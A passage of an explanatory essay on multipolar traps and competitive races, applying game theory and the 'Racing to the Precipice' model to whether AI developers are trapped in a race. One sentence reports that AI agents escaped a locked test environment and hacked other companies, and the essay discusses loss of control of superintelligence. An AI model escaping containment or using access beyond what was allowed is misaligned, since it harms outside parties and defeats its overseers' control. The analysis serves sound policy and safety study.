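With the payoffs in the first section's table, cooperators average 2*x* and defectors average 1 + 2*x*, so defectors are always 1 ahead and the equation becomes *dx/dt* = −*x*(1 − *x*). The share of cooperators falls slowly while defectors are rare, fastest when the two types are equally common, and slowly again near the end. The average payoff falls with it, from 2 to 1. A population of only cooperators would stay that way, but a single defector can start the decline. Wilberg accepts that cooperation can survive in other versions of the model, for example if players remember past games or mostly meet their neighbours.

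### What has limited such races

If nothing held this process back, people would have lost art, leisure and kindness long ago. Alexander gives four reasons why they haven't.

One is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and the fastest breeders multiply. Alexander thinks people today are living through a similar period of plenty, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the "dream time". While resources are plentiful, people can spend time on things that don't help them compete.

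There are also physical limits. A slave owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would get less work out of them, so even a purely greedy owner would stop short of the worst cruelty. Alexander adds that slavery in the American South was probably crueller than profit required. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay by the blogger Artir Kel, disputes this history, citing the economic historian Robert Fogel's view that Southern slavery was efficient. If Kel is right, physical limits restrained the owners less than Alexander supposed.

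The third restraint is that competitors often have to satisfy other people, as businesses do with customers and workers, and politicians do with voters. An Ethiopian coffee plantation fighting for survival still can't let its coffee get too bad, or Americans won't buy it, or let wages fall too far, or Ethiopians won't work there. Alexander regards these arrangements as one of civilisation's greatest advances, but also as fragile. If five workers apply for every job, the plantation can treat them worse, and it has no commercial reason to protect a rare bird that neither its workers nor its customers care about.

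The last is coordination, which Alexander thinks is the only one of the four that might hold in the long run. It requires an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments provide both, as do schools that punish cheating and students who shun cheaters. But the people who run such institutions themselves compete for jobs and votes. Alexander suggests that a king with no rivals would be free of these pressures, but everyone would be subject to one man's whims. Kel points out that kings compete with other kings.

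### How technology could remove the limits

Each of Alexander's traps begins with an opportunity to sacrifice something, and new technology creates such opportunities. Stimulants would let a slave owner overcome his slaves' need for sleep, and tracking devices would help him thwart their escapes. A pesticide might increase the coffee harvest but make drinkers ill without their knowing why. If robots picked the coffee, the plantation would not need to satisfy its workers. If robots could do every job better and more cheaply, most people would have no wages to spend, so companies wouldn't need to please them as customers either. A political party that could produce charisma on demand wouldn't need good policies.

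Alexander accepts that the internet helps people organise, but it also allows markets that nobody can trace or shut down. He expects that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would have more power than everyone trying to restrain it.

He draws much of this from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. Such a scenario might come about by itself, or people might aim for it because they thought it safer. It is harder to predict than a world with one ruler, because a forecaster also has to work out how the agents will treat one another. Bostrom asks readers to imagine machines that are cheaper and more skilful than people at almost every job. Some people might still find work where buyers prefer a human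 maker, as some already do with handcrafted goods.

Bostrom's scenarios matter most to Alexander's argument about plenty. Biological populations grow slowly, and children don't always take after their parents. Members of Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families, have calculated that if they began as 2% of the population and had eight children per family while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. This is correct if all the children stay, because the movement would quadruple each generation, growing from 2 people to 128 for every 98 others. But according to one of the movement's own articles, 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, an average of 1.6 of a couple's eight children would stay, and the movement would shrink.

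Software doesn't have this problem. A digital mind could copy itself exactly, and Bostrom expects that such minds could multiply until they occupied all the available hardware. Competition would then push each copy's income down to the cost of running it, leaving the copies at bare subsistence like the rats. Copies that used any computing power unproductively would lose out to copies that didn't. At the extreme, Bostrom imagines a technologically advanced economy in which nobody is conscious.

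Alexander thinks that without an extraordinary effort, either emulations, which are software copies of human minds, will compete until nothing of human value is left, or a superintelligence will pursue some arbitrary goal, such as turning everything into paperclips. A multipolar trap wouldn't leave people even one galaxy as a reserve, he argues, just as cancer cells don't spare the lungs even though the body needs oxygen. He hopes instead for a superintelligence with human values that would suppress all competition, an arrangement Bostrom calls a singleton.

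The emulations are a true multipolar trap. The paperclips are a different problem, as Kel objects, because a single inventor with no rivals could also build a machine with the wrong goal. Competition might make that mistake more likely by making inventors rush, but the essay doesn't examine how or by how much.

### How fierce is real competition?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's reasoning about perfect competition but denies that it describes the real world. Economists call a market perfectly competitive when it meets conditions such as many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry, full information and no transport costs. The price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit, which leaves sellers nothing to spend on anything else. Few real markets come close to meeting these conditions. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's fourteen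 examples and finds that each is usually milder than the theory predicts. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and almost no cells are cancerous.

This seriously weakens the claim that such races continue until everything that can be traded away is gone, but it does less to weaken the claim that they are wasteful. If a country spends 3% of its income on weapons because its neighbour does, it has still lost that income.

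Wilberg replies to Kel and other optimists that widespread cooperation today can't refute Alexander unless they also show that it doesn't depend on excess resources. That is fair, but it makes Alexander's theory hard to test, since almost any amount of kindness today is compatible with it and nobody knows when the excess will end. History is a partial test, because Mowshowitz notes that people had many things worth valuing even before they escaped subsistence. If so, excess resources can't be the whole explanation, and the other restraints must have been stronger than Alexander allows.

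Kel thinks Alexander wrongly assumes that people are entirely selfish and meet only once, when most real dilemmas repeat and most people care at least a little about others. Kel cites an experiment by Khadjavi and Lange in which prisoners often cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. For the country of electric shocks, he suggests that somebody could admit at a family dinner that the rules are absurd, the family could agree not to kill him, and they could each talk to trusted friends until the system collapses. This is a good answer for that country, where people only need to know that others will stop too. It wouldn't work on the lake, because a farmer who trusts his neighbours completely still gains $299 by switching off his filter.

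For the lake, Kel proposes a contract that takes effect only if all thousand farmers sign it, with a court to fine anyone who later cheats. Refusing no longer lets a farmer pollute while the others filter, because the contract doesn't take effect without his signature. Each farmer therefore signs, since he earns $700 if the contract takes effect and nothing if it doesn't.

The weak point, which Kel discusses, is that a farmer can demand a payment *P* from each of the others before he signs. He would then earn 700 + 999*P*, and they would each earn 700 − *P*. Since the alternative is zero, the others would still gain by paying him almost $700 each, and he could collect nearly the whole lake's profit. Every farmer has the same reason to hold out. If the others go ahead without him, he is in Mike's position and earns $999. Kel leaves such disputes to the courts. Because he relies on an outside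 enforcer, his solution is close to Alexander's own formula of agreements plus enforcement, and their remaining disagreement is about how large a government has to be.

Kel also checks whether places that compete for business abandon their rules in a race to the bottom. He cites Wheeler, who found no such race in air pollution, and Prakash and Potoski, who found none in environmental certification, while Olney found some evidence of one in employment protection. So the outcome depends on the rule, and it takes data to settle each case. World military spending has risen considerably since Kel wrote, which counts against his view that countries were moving away from arms races.

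His most useful objection is that if garment factory owners don't much care about their workers, low wages reflect what the owners want, and no coordination problem exists. To show that competitors are in a trap, one has to show that they hold the value they are giving up. Their saying so is weak evidence, because owners who don't care also have a reason to blame their competitors.

Neither critic applies their argument to the future that worries Alexander most. Kel sets aside competing emulations and a badly designed superintelligence as problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Mowshowitz says that everyday resistance to bad incentives won't be enough against a superintelligence or a similarly powerful optimising process. Their objections therefore don't refute Alexander's forecast, although neither critic gives much independent reason to believe it.

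### When holding something back wins

Alexander later described an advantage of weaker competition in his essay *Studies on Slack* (2020). Slack means spare resources, or freedom from immediate pressure. In fierce competition, anyone who tries a change that doesn't help immediately loses to those who didn't try it. Improvements that take several steps and do harm at first therefore never happen. Suppose a new method costs a company 5% of its income for three years and then doubles its income. A company with no reserves goes bankrupt before the method works, while one with savings ends up ahead of everyone.

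Competition also happens at several levels at once. The cells of a healthy body mostly don't compete with one another, which helps the body compete with other bodies. Selection between groups can favour restraint inside them. In one experiment, biologists selected beetle populations for having few adults. Cannibalism was more common in some of these populations, but in others the beetles took longer to mature or produced fewer young.

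The party that sacrifices the most therefore doesn't always win. But slack helps only parties that survive long enough to use it, so the argument is weakest where one early lead decides the contest.

### One cause or many?

Kel criticizes Alexander for grouping together problems that have different causes. In a dollar auction, the losing bidder must also pay, and people end up bidding far more than a dollar. This mostly happens to people who don't understand the rules. Las Vegas, which Alexander presents as a monument to Moloch, exploits a weakness in human biology. Explaining the rules should help bidders in the auction but would do little about Las Vegas. Wilberg, who defends the essay, agrees that no single model fits all fourteen examples.

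Richard Ngo goes further in *Meditations on Mot*, an essay Wilberg discusses. Ngo thinks people have to invent institutions that make coordination possible, and where they haven't, no hidden force is stopping them. He illustrates this with another Canaanite god, Mot, who represents the lack of technology. Blaming Moloch for failed coordination is like blaming Mot when medicine can't yet cure a patient's disease, when in fact nobody has found a cure yet. Ngo would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but not as an explanation.

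Ngo is right about the shocked citizens and the scientists with poor statistics, who only lack a way to act together. The rats are different, because selection removes any restraint that appears, and a new agreement among them would have to withstand that pressure in every generation. These objections don't refute Alexander's idea, but they narrow it to the claim that a shared value will disappear if giving it up brings a lasting advantage, those who keep it can't survive at a disadvantage, and nobody can enforce an agreement to keep it.

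### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

Alexander uses "multipolar trap" broadly, to cover both the fish farms, which are a tragedy of the commons, and arms races between countries that would both rather spend the money on schools. Many real situations fit more than one term, but the table uses the narrower sense of each, and each case in the last column fits only its own row.

| Pattern | What keeps it going | Would a better outcome last? | A case that fits only this pattern |
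|---|---|---|---|
| **Inadequate equilibrium** | Nobody gains by changing alone | Yes, once everyone has moved | Buyers and sellers stay on a poor classified ads site because the others are there |
| **Multipolar trap** | Competitors who keep a shared value lose out to those who give it up | Only with enforcement or some other restraint | Garment makers who would all like to pay more keep wages low so as not to lose customers |
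| **Tragedy of the commons** | Each user keeps the gain from a shared resource and bears a fraction of the damage | Only with enforcement or some other restraint | Households warm the climate by burning fuel for heat, though none is trying to outdo another |
| **Arms race** | Each side builds up its forces because the other does | Not necessarily, since one side may not want mutual restraint | Britain rearmed in the 1930s against Nazi Germany, which wanted conquest |

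## Whether AI developers are in such a trap

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma".

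The signatories may be right that competition traps them. But developers in a stag hunt would feel the same pressure, and a developer that wanted to race anyway could use its rivals as an excuse. The argument that frontier developers are in a trap has five premises:

1. Safety work costs speed.
2. Being first pays.
3. Rivals will not stop.
4. Much of the harm from a disaster falls on others, or on everyone.
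5. No one can bind the rest.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) diagnoses coordination failures with a similar list. Its mathematical argument depends on two conditions: defecting gives each party a higher payoff whatever the others do, and everyone would still prefer universal cooperation. Dasdan argues that AI development is such a tragedy only if its payoffs have that form, so the premises need to establish that they do.

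### The cost of safety

Alexander thought in 2025 that the safety rules then under debate would cost very little. His Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers rules like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly require the biggest companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and report alarming results. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, had budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work, which is at most 0.1% of the $25–75 billion cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the true cost closer to 1%. He adds another 1% for the outside audits and chip tracking that campaigners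 might ask for next.

He estimated that America has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this lead is worth one to two years. Losing 2% of America's computing power would reduce the ratio to about 9.8. If computing power grows at a steady rate, that loss would set America back three to six days.

That is a good answer to people who fear that such laws would give China the lead, but it covers only safety work that costs little. A company that holds back a finished model for three months loses that time even if the tests are cheap. Its closest American rival may also be much less than a year behind. And because a law imposes its costs on every American company, the estimate is little help in judging what a company would lose by taking precautions its competitors don't.

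Some safety work makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began largely as safety research and helped turn language models into useful chatbots. Alexander thinks it is too early to tell whether safety rules would slow America down or speed it up relative to China. For example, guarding data centres against a hostile AI also keeps out spies, and a small precaution might prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) likewise suggest that hurrying could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls development.

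Companies already have a commercial reason to do safety work that improves their products. The first premise is true of other safety measures, such as long tests and delayed releases.

### The prize for being first

Abraham and colleagues list what the first developer of human-level AI might gain, including influence over standards, new markets and military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2024, arguing that a country a few months behind might never catch up. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* tries to answer his argument.

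Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it arrived in a sudden leap and could stop nuclear powers from retaliating. Rivals could match gradual progress or interfere before it was complete. If AI spreads slowly through whole economies, as industrial technologies did, the country that leads in developing it may gain no decisive advantage.

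A country can also benefit from following. According to Alexander, most advances in America or China quickly spread to the other country or get stolen. He describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting AI models one or two years behind America's but putting them to work sooner in factories, robots and drones. Abraham and colleagues leave such second-mover advantages out of their model, and acknowledge that including them could change each country's choice.

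A company can feel pressure to be first even if it has no hope of dominating the world, because it needs customers, staff and new investment every year. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. The second premise is therefore strongest for ordinary commercial competition and weakest for permanent military dominance, the prize people most often use to justify extreme risks.

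### Whether rivals would stop

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The American Enterprise Institute objected that a ban in one country would give China an enormous advantage (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

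Alibaba's plans show that it was racing while others raced, but not whether it would stop if they did. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if the others stopped, so in that game the third premise is unnecessary. Developers who say they race only because others do are describing a stag hunt, even if they call it something else.

In a stag hunt, describing the situation as a race can start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of an AI race from those of describing AI development as one. They warn that the race narrative could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) describes the concern that people who think they are in a race treat ethical considerations as "impediments" and discard them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh don't deny that competition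 exists. Research groups were already competing for a small pool of talent, and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI.

The game shows how the narrative could become self-fulfilling. A government may prefer to hold back as long as its rival does, but if it hears that the rival will never stop, it starts to race. The rival sees this and concludes that it has to race as well. Each can then cite the other's behaviour as proof of the claim, even if the claim was false when first made.

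American companies have heavily promoted the narrative of an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings in which they argued for beating China, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen using the narrative in an essay against safety regulation. Much of the article comes from a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Alexander thought in 2025 that China's leaders didn't really believe in superintelligence, which would mean the two countries were not yet racing for the same thing.

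However, a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. Axios reported that by July 2026, Chinese models that anyone can download were closing the gap with American ones. Nobody has tested whether China would stop if the United States did, so the third premise remains an assumption about both countries.

### Who bears the harm

The fourth premise combines two claims that have opposite effects on a developer's incentive to race. The incentive is stronger if the harm falls on outsiders and weaker if it also falls on the developer.

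Some harms clearly fall on outsiders. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. But a loss of control that killed everyone would also kill the executives who had caused it. Roussel and colleagues call this a public cost, and if governments consider it bad enough compared with the prize, each has a selfish reason to stop.

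Even a purely selfish developer would therefore avoid very large risks of extinction. It would still accept more risk than everyone else wants, because it would share in the prize, while most of the people it endangers would not. The premise is correct on this point, but the worse the disaster, the less the premise explains why a well-informed developer would race.

### Who could bind the developers

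The fifth premise is true of companies in the same country only while their government fails to act. It is more plausible for countries. Aschenbrenner thinks any treaty would be unstable because the temptation to break out of it would be too great. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is no guide because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if another country fires first. Building superintelligence and using it would be the same act, he says, so a country that kept its promise not to build it could not retaliate against one that secretly did.

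In a working paper, Dasdan compares AI with past cases of successful arms control on eight dimensions and judges it less favourable for coordination on most of them. The judgement is qualitative, and Dasdan invites criticism from specialists.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that coordination requires binding commitments. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she observes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand because almost nobody gains by eating it. Her more serious examples include human cloning and genetic modification, which countries barely pursue even though they might gain a competitive edge. She knows of no explicit agreement between countries to avoid them, and China imprisoned a man who had edited babies' genes.

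These cases show that people don't always build whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, since a country that cloned people would wait decades for any benefit and wouldn't expect to dominate its neighbours.

### Racing against one's own interest

Grace also questions whether racing benefits the racer. She starts from a simple arms race, in which a country loses 1 by building weapons and takes 10 from its rival if it builds alone. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each country loses 10. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

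| Chance of doom if anyone builds | Neither builds | It builds alone | Its rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

In the first row, building is always better, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, each country does best by copying the other. In the last, which Grace calls the suicide race, building is a mistake even if the rival builds. With her payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt at a 45% chance of doom, and holding back becomes dominant at 90%. Grace says she made these numbers up. Her example shows that a rival's existence alone doesn't justify racing.

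Her friends reply that even a small chance of surviving is worth fighting for if the other side has worse values or would use AI more foolishly. To examine this, Grace built a second model, in which a developer's safety work also makes its rival's AI safer. In one case, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed, and would spoil a good outcome 5% of the time. The developer has a 50% chance of winning if it races and no chance if it puts all its effort into safety.

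Despite this apparent reason to race, the developer in the model does best by working only on safety. Half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and making the likely winner half safe is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely. The result depends on the rival using that work, which Grace's friends doubt. Grace herself doesn't think her models are very good, and she concludes only that plausible numbers can favour going faster or slower.

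*AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) distinguishes what developers are doing from what would benefit them. In its analogy, several cities are each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can, and nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but that doesn't show that any of them would gain by winning.

Katzke and Futerman apply a similar argument to countries. The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and argue that, if they are true, racing is extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the American project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's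 armed forces could also threaten the country that built it, and would probably have developed too quickly for its makers to learn to control it. If they did control it, the few people in control would have the means to overthrow their own democracy.

In their illustrative game, each country gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country should then refrain if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even inspections that are far from perfect could work.

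They also explain why a government might race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders think they would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they built, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if America doesn't. If they consider being at China's mercy as bad as losing control, they will build. By the same reasoning, they would stop if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

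In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. These arguments are convincing for governments that mainly want to survive. But a government may prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race and still prefer winning alone to both. Katzke and Futerman infer too quickly that any non-negligible danger removes the temptation to race. It disappears only when the danger is large enough relative to the value of winning.

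### A worked example

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. A lone racer gets 80 and the other gets 10. If both race, each gets 45. A disaster gives each of them −100 instead. It can't happen if both hold back, has probability *p* if one races, and has probability 2*p* if both do. These are one developer's expected payoffs:

| | Other holds back | Other races |
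|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 50 | 10 − 110*p* |
| **Race** | 80 − 180*p* | 45 − 290*p* |

If the other developer holds back, racing is better when 80 − 180*p* is more than 50, which means *p* is below 30/180, or about 16.7%. If the other developer races, racing is better when 45 − 290*p* is more than 10 − 110*p*, which means *p* is below 35/180, or about 19.4%.

Below 16.7%, racing is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 16.7% and 19.4%, each developer wants to do what the other does, so the game is a stag hunt. Above 19.4%, holding back is dominant.

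| *p* | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 71 | 4.5 | 30.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 18% | 50 | 47.6 | −9.8 | −7.2 | Stag hunt |
| 25% | 50 | 35 | −17.5 | −27.5 | Holding back is dominant |

The prisoner's dilemma can be very destructive near the highest *p* at which it occurs. At *p* = 16%, both developers race, the chance of disaster is 32%, and each has an expected payoff of −1.4, compared with 50 if both had held back. At 18%, a developer should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 52% likely to do so.

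The first threshold depends on how bad a disaster is relative to how good winning is. Compared with mutual restraint, a developer gains 30 by winning alone and loses 150 in a disaster, five times as much, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 5). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the same rule. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma ends at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%.

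The stag hunt covers a narrow range here because a second racer doubles the danger. If the chance of disaster were *p* whether one developer raced or both did, racing would be the best reply to a racer at every *p* below 100%, and the game would be a stag hunt at every *p* above 16.7%. A bigger prize for racing alone can also produce a game of chicken. If a lone racer got 90 and the other payoffs stayed the same, each developer would want to do the opposite of the other when *p* was between 19.4% and about 21.1%.

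Executives' public estimates of the risk don't show which game they are in. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk from AI at 10% or more, and infers that cooperation should be possible by the developers' own judgment. But someone who expects a 10% chance of disaster while everyone races is estimating 2*p*, so *p* would be only 5%, well within the range where the game is a prisoner's dilemma. For it to be a different game at that level of risk, they would have to consider disaster at least 19 times as bad as winning is good. Many people would, though a company's decisions may not reflect that.

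### When the developers disagree about the danger

So far both developers have agreed on *p*. Suppose instead that an optimist thinks *p* is 5% and a pessimist thinks it is 25%. The optimist then races and the pessimist holds back, whatever the other does.

The obstacle here is a dispute about facts, not a coordination failure. The optimist expects 71 from racing alone and only 50 from mutual restraint, so it would reject an agreement to hold back even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly. The pessimist is unhappy but expects to do even worse by racing. A convincing measurement of the danger would do more to resolve the dispute than a treaty. The pessimist could also pay the optimist to stop. The pessimist would gain 67.5 and the optimist would give up only 21, so a payment between those amounts would leave both better off by their own estimates.

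A less extreme pessimist, which thinks *p* is 18%, would like to hold back, but it races once it knows that the optimist will, because it expects −7.2 from racing and −9.8 from holding back. Both developers now race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Their disagreement has helped to create this trap, because the optimist's confidence leads the pessimist to race even though it thinks racing is a terrible idea.

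People who agree about the danger can also want different things. Grace mentions people who hope that advanced AI will arrive soon enough to save them from dying of old age. For them, delay is itself a harm. If mutual restraint were worth only 20 to each developer, both would prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint whenever *p* was below about 8.6%. Since they would be racing by choice, everyone else would have to stop them rather than help them cooperate.

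Formal models of the race between countries have mostly left out these possibilities. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, and list this assumption as a limitation of their model. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

A developer caught in a stag hunt would slow down if it were sure that its rivals had. One caught in a prisoner's dilemma would accept a rule that bound everyone, though it would be tempted to cheat. An optimistic developer would do neither. Nobody can observe these choices until someone offers such an assurance or rule, but there is indirect evidence of what developers would choose.

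Developers' private estimates of the risk would be the most useful evidence of whether they are in a trap. If the fastest developers think the danger is small and more cautious ones think it is large, disagreement explains much of the difference in their behaviour. If they all think it is large and race anyway, a trap is more likely. Internal documents are better evidence of what developers believe than interviews, because an executive may play down the danger to reassure investors or exaggerate it to make the technology sound powerful.

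Another test is how a developer responds to rules that would bind its competitors equally. A trapped developer should want such rules and be willing to pay for the inspections that make them work. Opposition suggests that it doesn't want mutual restraint, unless it has good reason to think the rules are badly designed or exempt an important rival. A developer that races only because of its rivals should also slow down when it gains a comfortable lead, whereas an optimist has no reason to.

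New evidence of danger should affect them differently too. An optimist who became convinced that *p* was 25% would stop even without an agreement. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma could raise their estimate from 5% to 15%, become much more worried, and still keep racing.

The July 2026 statement supports the view that AI developers are in such a trap, since employees of rival companies asked for a way to slow down that would apply to all of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also told reporters that pacing AI as it becomes more capable is "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. But the signatories asked for the ability to slow down if it becomes necessary, and an optimist who thinks it never will be necessary could sign that too.

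## How rivalry reduces safety in one-shot race models

A developer that decides to race must also decide how careful to be. In the simplest models of this choice, each team picks a level of safety once, without seeing what the others pick. Some other models let rivals watch each other and respond over time.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

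A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is enough for the weakest team to overtake the strongest if µ is 0.5, but too little to close most gaps if µ is 5.

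The only drawback of safety in this model is that it lowers a team's position in the race. If every team chose complete safety, the most capable one would win and nothing would go wrong. The most capable team also wins in each equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues describe, so cutting corners adds danger without changing who wins. The result closely resembles Alexander's multipolar traps.

### Two teams, worked through

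In one version of the race, two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this uncertainty resembled the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

If both teams choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.75 and the other does not, the first team's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 72% and its expected payoff rises to 0.54, so complete safety by both teams is not an equilibrium.

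To see where the cutting stops, suppose both teams are at the same level *s*, and one cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only in the half of cases where this team wins, so the cost is ε/2. The two balance at

*s* = µ/(2*e*),

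or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Here both teams choose *s* = 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team expects 0.25, half of what it would have got if both had been careful.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks. A weak team seldom wins, so its low safety seldom leads to disaster, but a little extra speed improves its chances of winning as much as it would a strong team's. In the example, safety is half of capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the chance of disaster is 67%.

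If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its advantage, Δ. When the leader chooses *s*, the other team has to go below *s* − Δ to win. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The trailing team therefore lets the leader win as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

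The same formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

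The percentages depend on the assumption that an AI built with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they aren't forecasts. The comparisons between them are more useful. Risk falls when capability matters more and when the teams mind losing less, and in every row it is lowest under complete ignorance.

The effect of letting teams also know about each other is less clear. With enmity at 0.5, openness is safer than secrecy until µ reaches about 1.7, and more dangerous above that. Under secrecy, the winner is reckless only when both teams happen to be weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows. Under openness, the winner is reckless whenever the two teams are close in capability, which becomes rare more slowly.

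### More teams

With *n* teams that know nothing, the safety level is µ/(*en*). A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are, but with more teams each one wins less often (one time in *n*), so its own recklessness is less likely to harm it. The next table keeps enmity at 0.5 and compares two teams with five.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
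|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When capabilities are public, adding teams narrows the average gap between the best two. The gap is µ/(*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it. More teams usually mean more risk, but five are safer than two when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five is seldom weak. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually helps, and that splitting them up would help only in rare circumstances.

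### When luck helps decide the winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and more than 99% if *m* is 10. The original model is the limit as *m* goes to infinity.

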